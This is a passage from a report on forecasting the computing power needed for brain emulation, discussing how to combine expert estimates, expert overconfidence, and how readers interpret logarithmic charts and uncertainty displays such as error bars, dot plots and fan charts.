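| Arithmetic mean | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2061 | 2.5 × 10^42 | 2159 |
| Geometric mean | 10^21.7 | 2045 | 10^27 | 2074 |
| Median | 10^22 | 2047 | 10^23.5 | 2055 |

The arithmetic mean again mostly reflects the highest estimate. The geometric mean weights every expert equally on a logarithmic scale, but one extreme view still moves the date by 29 years. With the median, the date moves by only eight years, but the median ignores how far away the extreme estimates are, even if an expert had a good reason for giving one.

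### Two experts who disagree

Experts often give a distribution instead of a single number. Suppose one expert centres R on 10^15 and another on 10^22, and each is 95% sure of being within one order of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, each expert's distribution is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude.

One way to combine them is to average their probabilities. For any value x, the forecaster asks both experts how likely R is to be below x, and averages the answers:

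F(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x)) / 2

The other way is to average their quantiles. For any probability p, the forecaster asks both experts for the value that log R has a chance p of falling below, and averages those values:

Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + Q₂(p)) / 2

Averaging probabilities gives two peaks, at 10^15 and 10^22, each with half of the probability. It puts the chance that R lies between 10^17 and 10^20 at only about one in 30,000. Averaging quantiles gives a single peak at 10^18.5, as narrow as either expert's own, with a 95% range from 10^17.5 to 10^19.5. Both experts think R is almost certainly outside that range. The low expert puts the chance that R is above 10^17.5 at less than one in three million, and the high expert gives the same chance that it is below 10^19.5.

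On the trendline used above, averaging the probabilities implies that the crossing either happened between about 2003 and 2014 or will happen between about 2041 and 2053. Averaging the quantiles gives a single range of 2022 to 2033. From the second range, a reader would conclude that the crossing is happening about now, which both experts rule out.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives a lower variance. Here both means are at 10^18.5, and the standard deviation is 3.5 orders of magnitude for averaged probabilities and 0.5 for averaged quantiles.

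They still see a good case for averaging quantiles. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared it with averaging probabilities, using professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Averaged quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. This makes sense if forecasters see the same economy and make different small errors, because the errors partly cancel.

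How much averaging helps depends on where the true value lies. *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* proposes a scoring rule based on "bracketing", under which a combined quantile should score better than a randomly chosen forecaster's only if the forecasts fall on both sides of the true value. If R is 10^18.5, our two experts are each wrong by 3.5 orders of magnitude and their average is exactly right. If R is 10^15.2, the average is wrong by 3.3 orders, which is barely better than picking an expert at random. So averaging quantiles makes sense if the experts are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. It makes much less sense if they disagree about whether an emulation can leave out the brain's chemistry, because the true value may well be close to one expert's estimate.

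*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports less favourable evidence from 49 studies of expert judgement. Cooke checked whether the true values fell inside the combined ranges as often as they should. Averaged quantiles failed at the 5% level in 28 studies. Averaging probabilities failed in two studies with equal weights, and in three when experts with a better record on test questions got more weight. A perfectly calibrated method would fail in two or three studies by chance.

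Cooke's result seems the better guide for a quantity like R, because averaging quantiles hides how far apart the experts are. Unlike averaging quantiles, averaging probabilities also gives the same distribution whether the forecaster works in FLOP/s or in logarithms. Averaging the two experts' quantiles in plain FLOP/s would move the peak from 10^18.5 to about 10^21.7, which the trend would reach nearly 18 years later.

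Averaging probabilities can also make the median almost meaningless. If the distribution has two peaks and the experts have nearly equal weight, a median date reported alone reflects only which expert got slightly more weight. There is hardly any probability between the peaks, so a tiny change in the weights moves the median across the gap. Lowering the low expert's weight from 51% to 49% raises the median from 10^16 to 10^21 and makes the median crossing date 27 years later.

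Another compromise is to take the median of the experts' probabilities at each value. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, this is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But suppose two experts say 10^15 and a third says 10^22. The median puts all the probability at 10^15, while the mean leaves a third of it at 10^22. Dropping the minority view seems too strong for an unsettled dispute.

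### Ranges that are too narrow

If the two experts mean the same thing by R, at most one of their ranges can contain it. Each claimed to be 95% sure, so at least one of them was probably overconfident. Averaging quantiles keeps that overconfidence, since the width of the combined range is just the average of the widths of the experts' ranges.

Overconfidence of this kind is common. Researchers measure it by asking people for ranges on questions with known answers. Half of the true values should fall between a person's 25% and 75% points, and only 2% should fall outside the 1% and 99% points. The share that falls outside those outer points is called the surprise index. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a 1969 report by Alpert and Raiffa, in which twice as many true values fell outside people's 25% to 75% ranges as inside.

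Specialists also give ranges that are too narrow. In a 1970s study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, seven geotechnical engineers predicted what height of additional soil an embankment could bear before it collapsed. None of their 50% ranges contained the true height. If the ranges had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128.

Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), looked for the same problem in physics, where later measurements can test the error bars that researchers publish. Of 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958, three missed the modern value by more than 2.3 standard errors, a surprise index of 11%. The middle ranges contained the modern value 41% of the time. The sample is small, but they found a similar pattern for other constants. Recommended values, which pool many measurements,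 can be wrong too. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second for the speed of light. The modern value is 299,792.458, which differs from his by about four times his margin of error.

Later work on much larger samples found the same thing. In about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from particle physics to medicine, disagreements of five standard errors occurred up to 100,000 times as often as a normal distribution would predict. Particle physicists now generally wait for a result of at least five standard errors before announcing a discovery, partly because many weaker results failed to hold up.

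The physicists were still better calibrated than most people in laboratory studies, where Henrion and Fischhoff put the typical surprise index at 20% to 40%. If a brain expert were that overconfident, a 98% range of one order of magnitude either way would need to be about 1.8 to 2.8 orders either way. At a decade time of 5.5 years, the range of dates would widen from 11 years to between 20 and 30 years.

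This is only a rough guide, because Alpert and Raiffa found that overconfidence varies widely between people and between questions, so no single correction suits everyone. The evidence from physics may also understate the overconfidence in estimates of R, because physicists had a well-defined quantity and could check each other's measurements, while nobody has yet measured R. Sharma's range of one order of magnitude either way is especially suspect. Carlsmith, who spent far longer on the question, leaves up to a 10% chance that even the narrower goal of matching the brain's tasks needs more than 10^21, which is 10,000 times the top of Sharma's range.

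### Should each case have a probability?

A forecaster can avoid pooling by giving a date for each emulation level and letting readers decide which level is right. Climate researchers argued about a similar choice in 2001. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100, but had given no probabilities for either.

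The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is. If experts refused to estimate the probabilities, he argued, less knowledgeable people would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on people's choices, which offer no repeated trials from which to calculate frequencies and may change in response to a forecast. They worried that assigning probabilities would replace honest uncertainty with invented expert opinion.

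Schneider's warning applies well to the roadmap, which gives a figure for R at eight levels. A reader who treats those levels as equally likely gets a median of 10^25.5. This is above the whole range that the workshop favoured, because half of the eight are levels 7 to 10. Only two participants in the informal poll thought that elements at levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, and they meant mainly for the earliest emulations. The number of cases listed at each end can act as a set of weights, even if the list looks neutral.

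Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is weaker here, at least for the biology. Whether an emulation needs chemical detail doesn't depend on what anyone forecasts, and a probability can be a degree of confidence rather than a frequency, as Carlsmith's 10% explicitly is. The objection is stronger for budgets and the growth of computing, which depend on people's choices. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* deals with those through five scenarios for the world's AI computing power in 2050, from about 10^23 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s, and warns against giving any one of them much weight. But it labels them from "highly conservative" to "highly optimistic", and many readers will take the "moderate" one as the forecast.

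The best argument for a pooled distribution is that people have to act. Suppose a government can spend $10 million now on a precaution that will save $100 million if supply reaches R by 2040, and nothing otherwise. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of supply reaching R by then is above 10%. On the trendline used above, supply has already passed level 4 and will reach level 5 in 2047 and level 6 in 2063. So the decision depends on whether there is more than a 10% chance that level 4 or something simpler is enough. A list of three dates doesn't include that probability, but the government is in effect judging whether it is above 10% when it buys the precaution or declines.

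Defenders of separate cases can reply that the list at least shows which question matters, while a pooled distribution would hide it. Some decisions don't need weights, because the same choice is best in every case. Experts can also learn a lot about an uncertainty without quantifying it. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, defend this kind of inquiry with examples from the history of measuring the speed of light. These points are true, but they don't help the government whose decision depends on the weights.

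The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a middle course, potential surprise, which James Derbyshire defends in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical and practical cornerstone* (2026). It gives each outcome a degree of surprise instead of a probability. Levels 4 and 5 could both be entirely unsurprising, while level 10 would be astonishing. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding another level to the list doesn't require changing the others. But they can't be compared with a threshold like the government's 10%.

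A better argument for separate cases is that some of the disagreement about R comes from different definitions. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks and 10^22 FLOP/s is needed to emulate the brain, both figures are right, so it makes no sense to assign each a probability of being the true value of R.

Readers usually know which definition they care about, so the forecaster's uncertainty about their choice is a weak reason to pool the definitions into one weighted forecast. Someone who wants to preserve a particular person's memories gains nothing from a forecast in which half of the probability belongs to machines that do the same work without those memories.

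The definition can also depend on the date of the emulation. The two workshop participants who thought the first emulation might need level 8 or 9 expected most later ones to run at level 4 or 5, once researchers had learned what to leave out. They could consistently have given 10^27 or more for the first emulation and 10^18 to 10^22 for a mature one, so pooling those answers would make a single view look like a disagreement.

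If our two experts were both estimating how much computing an emulation needs, the forecaster can reasonably average their probabilities and should show both peaks. If one was estimating what it takes to do the brain's tasks and the other what it takes to emulate the brain, they haven't disagreed, and the forecaster should give each estimate a separate forecast with its own range.

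## How readers understand logarithmic charts

A chart of brain-computing requirements needs a logarithmic vertical axis because a linear one can't show the largest and smallest values together. *Lost in Magnitudes* (Batziakoudi, Rey and colleagues, 2024) points out that a linear scale on a screen about 1,000 pixels high can't show values more than three orders of magnitude apart. If the top of the screen is 10^25 FLOP/s, each pixel represents 10^22 FLOP/s. The roadmap's level 5, at 10^22, is then one pixel above the bottom, and level 4, at 10^18, is a ten-thousandth of a pixel above it.

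The supply line is just as hard to see. If it starts at LineShine's speed and rises tenfold every 5.5 years, it takes until 2047 to rise one pixel and less than 17 more years to rise the other 999. A reader could therefore find only the latest crossing dates.

### Gaps, slopes and errors

A logarithmic axis makes all the requirements visible, but a big disagreement can look small because every factor of ten takes up the same height. Suppose a chart 15 centimetres tall covers every published value, from 10^12 to 10^43. Each order of magnitude gets about half a centimetre, so the thousandfold gap between 10^15 and 10^18 takes up about a tenth of the chart's height. If the trend grows tenfold every 5.5 years, that gap equals 16.5 years of growth.

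The angle of the supply line depends on the range of the vertical axis as well as on the growth rate, so readers cannot judge the growth rate from the angle alone. On a square chart that covers 60 years, a supply line with a decade time of 5.5 years rises at about 40 degrees if the vertical axis runs from 10^12 to 10^25. If the forecaster extends the axis to 10^43 to include the molecular estimate, the same line rises at only 19 degrees.

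On a logarithmic chart, an error range of one order of magnitude either side of 10^18 looks symmetrical, although the upper end is 9 × 10^18 away and the lower end only 9 × 10^17. This symmetry is right for a crossing date, since each factor of ten moves the date by the same number of years.

Bars are a bad choice for a logarithmic axis because their length depends on where the axis starts. The bar for 10^25 is about twice as long as the bar for 10^18 if the axis starts at 10^12, and eight times as long if it starts at 10^17. The actual ratio between the two values is ten million. Horizontal lines or dots avoid this problem because they show values by position.

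### Extending a curve by eye

Most people are bad at predicting exponential growth by intuition. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants the start of a series that grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year and asked them for its value in the tenth year. Continuing the series gives about 22,000, but 90% of participants guessed less than half of that.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes a simple model that fits such guesses. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extend it as if the factor were

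α · e^(βb)

where α is 1 or a little more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would expect a quantity that grows tenfold every 5.5 years to take 27.5 years to do so. A requirement four orders of magnitude away would seem to be 110 years off instead of 22.

A chart with a trendline spares the reader this task. Without a trendline, a logarithmic axis should make the task easier, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extrapolate linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. The researchers varied the axis, the noise in the data, and whether people pointed to their answer or gave a number. People extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias, but tended to underestimate exponential ones. The choice of axis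 was one of the factors that could reduce this error.

A 2021 study of epidemic curves by Florian Hutzler and colleagues found a clearer benefit. People who saw logarithmic charts made more accurate estimates than people who saw linear ones. Changing the range of the vertical axis affected predictions only on the linear charts, which suggests that the change from 40 degrees to 19 might not mislead readers.

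### The COVID-19 experiments

Other experiments during the pandemic found that logarithmic charts made people's judgements worse. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) asked roughly 2,000 Americans whether COVID-19 deaths in the country had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. Half the participants saw total deaths charted on a linear axis, and half saw them on a logarithmic one. In the linear group 84% answered correctly, compared with only 41% in the logarithmic group, according to a summary for the London School of Economics, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020).

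With two possible answers, 41% is worse than guessing, probably because the logarithmic curve was flattening. It flattened because the percentage growth rate was falling, but the number of new deaths was still rising, so a reader who compared how far the curve rose each week would pick the wrong week. The gap was even wider for a similar question about a made-up infection. The regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered it correctly.

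Both questions asked how many deaths were added, which a linear axis shows directly and a logarithmic one doesn't. When readers of the summary raised this, Romano and colleagues agreed that the logarithmic chart might work better for other questions. One example, which they hadn't tested, was asking when infections in one country would catch up with those in another. That is close to asking for a crossing date.

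Participants also predicted the total number of American deaths one week ahead. The linear group's average prediction was 63,429 and the logarithmic group's was 71,250, but the real total was 54,256. Both groups guessed too high, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants guessed too low. American deaths were no longer growing at a constant percentage rate by then, so the task did not test whether people can extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

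Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, tested whether logarithmic axes worsen predictions. They showed 403 people case counts for an imaginary country, which grew along an exact exponential curve, on either a linear or a logarithmic chart, and asked for predictions up to ten days ahead. Most predictions in both groups were too low. The planned tests found no difference between the groups. The logarithmic group's errors were slightly larger on average only in an analysis that Ryan and Evers chose after seeing that their planned method left obvious outliers in the data. The same thing happened in a study of 266 people that used real case counts from four countries. A third study, of 891 people, did find larger errors with logarithmic axes for all four countries it used, but the evidence that these axes worsen predictions is weaker than the paper's title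 suggests.

In that third study, people who saw logarithmic charts also rated the growth and danger of the virus lower, saw less need for government action, and reported weaker intentions to wear masks and keep their distance. The effects were roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on seven-point scales. For danger and policy, they were larger when the chart also included curves for the ten countries with the most cases, which may matter for a brain-emulation chart that shows many computing requirements. An earlier version of the paper, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reports that education reduced the effects but didn't eliminate them.

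Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, found no such effect. In early April 2020 they divided 2,500 Canadians into three groups and showed one a linear chart of Canadian cases, another a logarithmic chart, and the third no chart. The groups gave nearly the same answers about whether they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected people to return to work.

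This seems to contradict Romano and colleagues, who concluded that the scale changes policy preferences. But their unadjusted results also show no detectable difference on any of their four policy questions. Before adjustment, the group shown the linear chart would have kept businesses closed 2.3 days longer, which could easily be chance. The difference grew to 15 to 17 days only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the charts.

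That adjustment is a problem because the axis itself affected understanding. People who read a logarithmic chart correctly are probably better with numbers than people who read a linear one correctly, so the comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. The experiment is strong evidence that the axis affects comprehension, but only weak evidence that it affects policy views.

The real disagreement is between Ryan and Evers's third study and the Canadian one. Ryan and Evers asked for judgements about several countries, including some that most participants probably knew little about. Sevi and colleagues asked Canadians about a policy they were living under, and 54% gave it the highest possible score. The researchers suggest that these participants had already made up their minds or had seen many similar charts. Few readers have firm views on how much computing a brain emulation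 needs, so a chart's design could influence them more than it influenced the Canadians, though no experiment has tested this.

### Reading a crossing date

To find a crossing date on a brain-computing chart, the reader follows a requirement's horizontal line to the supply line, then looks straight down to the year. The years are on a linear axis, so a reader can get the date right without understanding the logarithmic axis. The poor scores in the COVID-19 experiments are therefore less worrying for crossing dates than they first appear.

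The closest test to reading a crossing date is in *Graphical Perception in a Pandemic*, a set of slides on research by Emily Robinson, Reka Howard and Susan Vanderplas. The researchers gave 300 people three kinds of task with exponential data on linear and logarithmic axes. One task was to estimate how long a population of imaginary creatures would take to double. Participants had to find the starting population, double it, find where the trend reached that level and read off the year. Reading a crossing date is easier because the chart already has a line at the target level.

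In another task, participants had to pick out the chart that differed from the rest. They spotted a curve among straight lines more easily than a straight line among curves. This is an advantage of logarithmic axes for a supply trend, because a change in the growth rate appears as a bend in a straight line.

Readers need the vertical axis to judge how far apart the requirements are, but they can misread values on it. *Reclaiming the Horizon* (2023) tested five types of chart on 90 people from universities, with values from 1 to 100,000. Almost everyone could tell which of two marked values was larger. But people who used an ordinary logarithmic line chart misread single values by 14% on average, excluding outliers, and some were wrong by a whole power of ten.

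Batziakoudi and colleagues tested bar charts with values across seven orders of magnitude. Their 132 participants read single values about as accurately on a logarithmic axis as on the alternatives designed for large ranges, but were worse at estimating the ratio between two values. They had spent a median of eight minutes on instructions and passed a comprehension test, so a casual reader would probably do worse.

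Misreading a single value may do little harm to a forecast. According to research that Batziakoudi and colleagues cite, a common mistake is to treat the space between two labelled ticks as linear. A reader who does this takes the point halfway between 10^18 and 10^19 to be 5.5 × 10^18 instead of 3.2 × 10^18. The error is never more than 0.27 orders of magnitude, which shifts a forecast date by about a year and a half at a decade time of 5.5 years. Misreading by a whole tick shifts it by 5.5 years. Mistaking a ten-millionfold disagreement for a modest one is worse, because the reader might then treat a single crossing date as settled.

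Even trained scientists can misread logarithmic charts. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, found at least one logarithmic axis in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015. They then surveyed nearly 1,000 members of the Ecological Society of America and found that many had misconceptions about logarithms. But the survey tested only charts with two logarithmic axes, according to *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation*, an account of the project. On such charts, a straight line represents a power law instead of exponential growth. A brain-computing chart has an ordinary time axis, so the ecologists might have read it better.

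### Remedies

Forecasters need a logarithmic scale for brain-emulation computing because the published requirements span 31 orders of magnitude. Perceptual Edge's *Logarithmic Confusion* recommends such scales only for readers trained to think in logarithms, so forecasters writing for other readers have to make the chart easier to read.

The simplest step is to label the axis with powers of ten. Calling Bullshit's *Logarithmic scales* argues, without testing it, that such labels are hard to miss, whereas an axis that gives only the logarithms is easy to misread. A reader who overlooked the word "log" would see requirements of 18 and 25 and think the second was about 40% higher. Labels alone may not be enough. Romano and colleagues explained the scale in words beside each chart, much as newspapers did, and most of the logarithmic group still answered wrongly. Longer teaching may work better,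 although people with more mathematical education seem to gain more from a short lesson on exponential growth.

Batziakoudi and colleagues tested a redesigned axis that gives every power of ten a band of equal height, like a logarithmic axis, but spaces the values evenly inside each band, so that 5.5 × 10^18 is halfway between 10^18 and 10^19. People estimated ratios more accurately with it. It would suit a chart of requirements alone, but not one that includes the supply line, because steady exponential growth would no longer appear as a straight line. The line would be ten times steeper at the top of each band than at the bottom and would have a kink at every power of ten. Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka reported in 2024 that an extended logarithmic display improved forecasts of exponential growth, though some difficulties remained.

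A second vertical axis could translate the requirements into years. If supply starts at LineShine's speed in late 2026 and has a decade time of 5.5 years, the axis would label 10^22 "20 years from now" and 10^25 "37 years from now". Equal distances on this axis represent equal numbers of years, so readers who assume a linear scale will read it correctly. But the labels hold for only one growth rate, and a chart with two supply lines would need two sets of them.

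The second axis could also show costs. At the V100 chip's price of about $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s, the processors would cost $100 million for 10^18 FLOP/s, $1 trillion for 10^22, and $1 quadrillion for 10^25, which is several times the world's annual economic output. These costs make the gap between levels 4 and 6 hard to overlook, even though the cost axis is also logarithmic. None of these experiments tested a second axis of either kind.

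An older paper, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reports that people misjudged exponential change much less when the series fell than when it rose, whether they saw numbers or graphs. Even with a falling series, only about a quarter of those who saw numbers did as well as the mathematical standard. A forecaster could apply this without changing the crossing date by plotting the price of enough computing power for one emulation falling towards a fixed budget, instead of computing power rising towards a requirement.

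Romano and colleagues suggest that news organisations should at least show both scales. They considered testing a pair of charts but decided to use larger groups instead. They expected that people who saw both charts would rely on the linear one. For brain computing, those readers would learn little from a linear panel in FLOP/s, because nearly all the requirements would be on the bottom line. A linear panel of crossing dates would be more useful. It could show level 4 in 2025, level 5 in 2047 and level 6 in 2063, beneath a logarithmic panel that shows where the dates come from.

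The caption can also state the ratio in words, for example that level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so that readers don't have to work it out from the axis. This takes little effort and probably helps, though none of the experiments tested it. People have trouble grasping numbers above a million, so the caption should also give the difference in years, which is 38.5 years at a decade time of 5.5 years.

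## How readers understand uncertainty bands

A chart that draws supply and the requirement as single lines shows when they cross but not how far off that date might be. To show this uncertainty, forecasters add an error bar, a shaded band or another picture of a probability distribution. Readers can draw different conclusions from different displays of the same numbers.

| Display | What it draws | How a reader finds a probability |
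|---|---|---|
| Error bar | A line that spans a range, usually around an average | Find out which range it is, then guess how likelihood varies inside it |
| Shaded band | The same kind of range at every date along a trendline | The same, one date at a time |
| Fan chart | Bands nested inside each other, darkest in the middle, each with a stated probability | Add up the bands |
| Density plot | A curve that is higher where values are more likely | Judge what share of the area under the curve lies in the range |
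| Quantile dot plot | A fixed number of equally likely outcomes, one dot each | Count dots |
| Sample trajectories | Possible futures drawn at random, all together or one after another | Count the futures in which the event happens |

*Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) describes two variants of the density plot. A violin plot mirrors the density curve to form a shape that is wider at more likely values, and a gradient plot is more opaque at those values.

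### Error bars

Error bars, the simplest of these displays, are also ambiguous. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, looked at 46 visualisation papers that charted averages and found unlabelled error bars in 22 of them. Labelled bars variously showed the full range, a 95% or 80% confidence interval, a standard error, a standard deviation or a multiple of the interquartile range. Suppose a supply chart has error bars extending half an order of magnitude either way, and supply grows tenfold every 5.5 years. If the bars are 95% intervals, there is a 95% chance that the crossing date is within about three years of the central estimate. If they are standard deviations, the chance is about 68%.

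Correll and Gleicher then tested 240 people online in three experiments. In the first, 96 people each saw 36 charts of an average with its margin of error, such as a candidate's share of a poll, and a red dot that marked a possible result. They predicted whether the real result would be above or below the dot and rated how likely the dot was. People who saw a bar chart with error bars rated dots inside the bar as likelier than equally likely dots the same distance above it. People who saw box, gradient or violin plots didn't make this mistake. On a chart of computing requirements, a solid bar that rises to 10^18 FLOP/s could make 10^16 look more plausible than 10^20 even if the two were equally likely.

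In the second experiment, 48 people judged bar charts with the possible result given in words. Those who could see the error bars gave the expected answer in 92% of trials. Those who had the margin of error only in words did so in 62%, yet they were more confident (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). Stating the margin of error in a caption is therefore a poor substitute for drawing the range.

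In the third, 96 people compared two averages and predicted a winner. Those shown bar charts predicted larger victories and were slightly more confident, by about 0.2 points out of seven, even when the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants had nothing at stake. Correll and Gleicher partly blame the hard ends of error bars, which encourage readers to treat every value as either in or out. A shaded band can also have sharp edges, though they didn't test bands along a trendline. They recommend gradient and violin plots but found little difference between the two.

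### Dots that readers can count

Bus arrivals are a closer match for crossing dates, because both are uncertain times. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dot plot for a phone app. To make one with 20 dots, the designer divides the forecast into 20 equally likely slices, puts a dot at each slice's median, and stacks the dots that land close together. A passenger who will accept a one-in-20 chance of missing the bus counts one dot from the left and gets to the stop by the time it marks.

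The team asked 541 people, 90% of them already users of the app, to estimate probabilities such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. Each person used four displays: a density plot, 20 dots, 100 dots and 50 thin stripes. With 20 dots, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With density plots, the standard deviation was about 1.15 times as large, a difference of one to three points. A hundred dots did no better than a density plot, perhaps because people gave up counting. The 20-dot display was also the only one with which more confident people tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was weak.

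This advantage is modest and concerns reading a chart, not acting on it. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested decisions about when to catch a bus. Dot plots made performance more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points less than in the control group. Cumulative plots, which show the probability that the bus has come by each time, did nearly as well. Both worked better than a written probability, whose usefulness depended on which probability the text gave.

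A cumulative plot suits a government that will act if there is more than a 10% chance of a crossing by 2040, because it can read that chance straight off the curve. A dot plot has a different advantage, which is that it can include futures in which the event never happens. Sandberg's main simulation of brain emulation, for example, fits neatly into 20 dots. Four go in a box marked "never", since hardware levelled off too early in 20% of scenarios. The other 16 go on a time axis, four in each of these periods:

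- before 2053
- 2053 to 2064
- 2064 to 2080
- after 2080

Eight of the 20 dots fall before 2064, so readers can see that the chance of emulation by then is 40%, even though 2064 is the median date among the scenarios in which emulation succeeds.

Where the forecaster prints the median also matters. Kay and colleagues first put the predicted minute at the edge of the screen, but concluded that this let people pay too little attention to the uncertainty, so they moved the number onto the distribution. A large "2064" in the title of a brain-emulation chart could cause the same problem.

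### Comparing two uncertain quantities

Readers have a harder task when a brain-emulation chart shows one band for computing supply and another for the requirement. To estimate the chance that supply is sufficient in 2040, they have to judge how often one uncertain quantity exceeds another.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested this kind of judgement on 288 people, 96 for each display. The story was about chemicals in vials of seawater. One group saw error bars and another saw violin plots. The third saw an animation that showed a new randomly drawn outcome every 0.4 seconds. For questions about a single chemical, the three displays did about equally well, except that the animation made it harder to estimate an average when the outcomes varied a lot. For the question of how often there was more of chemical B than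 of chemical A, the average errors were very different:

| Correct answer | Error with animation (points) | Error with violin plots (points) | Error with error bars (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| 85%, with A and B correlated | 10 | 63 | 60 |

In the last row, the amounts of A and B rose and fell together, and only the animation could show this. In a brain forecast, errors in the computing requirement and the trendline can also be linked, and two separate bands do not show that link.

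Perceptual Edge's *HOPs, Skips, and Jumps to Silly Visualizations* calls the study "nonsense" and its researchers naive about how people actually use charts, which seems too harsh given the size of the errors. But a fair objection to using the result as a case for animation is that a designer who knew the question could have plotted the difference between B and A, so that readers needed only one distribution. The equivalent here is to plot the distribution of crossing dates, so that readers don't have to work it out from two overlapping bands.

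Animation may still help readers judge the shape of a trend. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, compared animated outcomes with error bars and with static sets of lines, and favoured animation for people without training. Animation takes some patience to watch, though, and it needs a screen, so it can't be used in a printed report.

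### Fan charts and the hurricane cone

The best-known fan charts come from the Bank of England, which began publishing one for inflation in 1996. In the later design, the darkest band covers 30% of outcomes, the next pair of bands another 30%, and the outermost pair another 30%. The remaining 10% lies in the white space outside the fan, where a reader could easily assume that no outcome will fall. In October 2022 British inflation reached 11.1%, far above the fans published a year earlier.

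In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, published a review of the Bank of England's forecasting. It recommended dropping the fan charts and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. The review found that the charts had weak conceptual foundations, attracted little public attention, and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly. Later in 2024 its rate-setters began to discuss three cases for how quickly inflationary pressure would fade, and the Bank's May 2025 report set out one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation.

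Unlike a fan chart, a scenario can show why a forecast might be wrong. This is useful for brain emulation, where readers need to know that level 4 leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. But some decisions still depend on the odds, so the Bank's move isn't a reason to stop publishing probabilities.

Hurricane forecasters have a similar problem with the "cone of uncertainty", which the US National Hurricane Center draws around a storm's predicted track. The cone widens with time because track forecasts get worse further ahead. Forecasters base its width on past errors and expect the storm's centre to leave it about a third of the time. Kenneth Broad and colleagues reported in 2007 that many people in Florida misread the cone during the 2004 season. Some focused on the line down the middle, but Hurricane Charley came ashore well south of that line, though still inside the cone. In a 2016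 experiment by Ian Ruginski and colleagues, people who saw a cone were more likely to think that the storm itself would grow.

Drawing many possible tracks instead of a cone reduces that mistake, but Lace Padilla and colleagues found in 2017 that people expected more damage at a location when one of the sample tracks happened to pass through it. Similarly, if a chart shows 20 possible supply lines and one crosses level 5 in 2041, some readers may attach too much importance to 2041.

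### Vertical and horizontal bands

Software usually calculates the band around a supply trend vertically, as a range of computing power for each year. A reader who wants a date has to read the band horizontally, at the level of computing power that emulation requires. The vertical and horizontal ranges have different shapes.

In the simple example from the start of the report, supply is 10^15 FLOP/s in 2025 and has a decade time of five years. If supply is as volatile as transistor prices have been, the vertical 95% range in 2040 runs from about 5 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. On a logarithmic axis, the ends are equally far from the central value of 10^18. The horizontal range for a requirement of 10^18 FLOP/s runs from 2035 to 2049, five years before the central date and nine years after it. The dates are lopsided because the band keeps widening, so its lower edge takes much longer to reach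 the requirement than a line parallel to the central forecast would.

Readers who see a symmetrical band will probably expect the range of dates to be symmetrical too. The forecaster can prevent this by drawing a horizontal bar along the requirement line from 2035 to 2049, with the years printed at its ends.

The computing requirement can have its own range, which appears on the same chart as a horizontal strip. Using the same grey shading for the strip and the supply band wrongly suggests that they show the same kind of uncertainty. Supply will vary from year to year, and its band widens because future shocks accumulate. The requirement for a given emulation at a given speed is fixed, so its strip shows what researchers don't know and stays the same width until they learn more about the brain.

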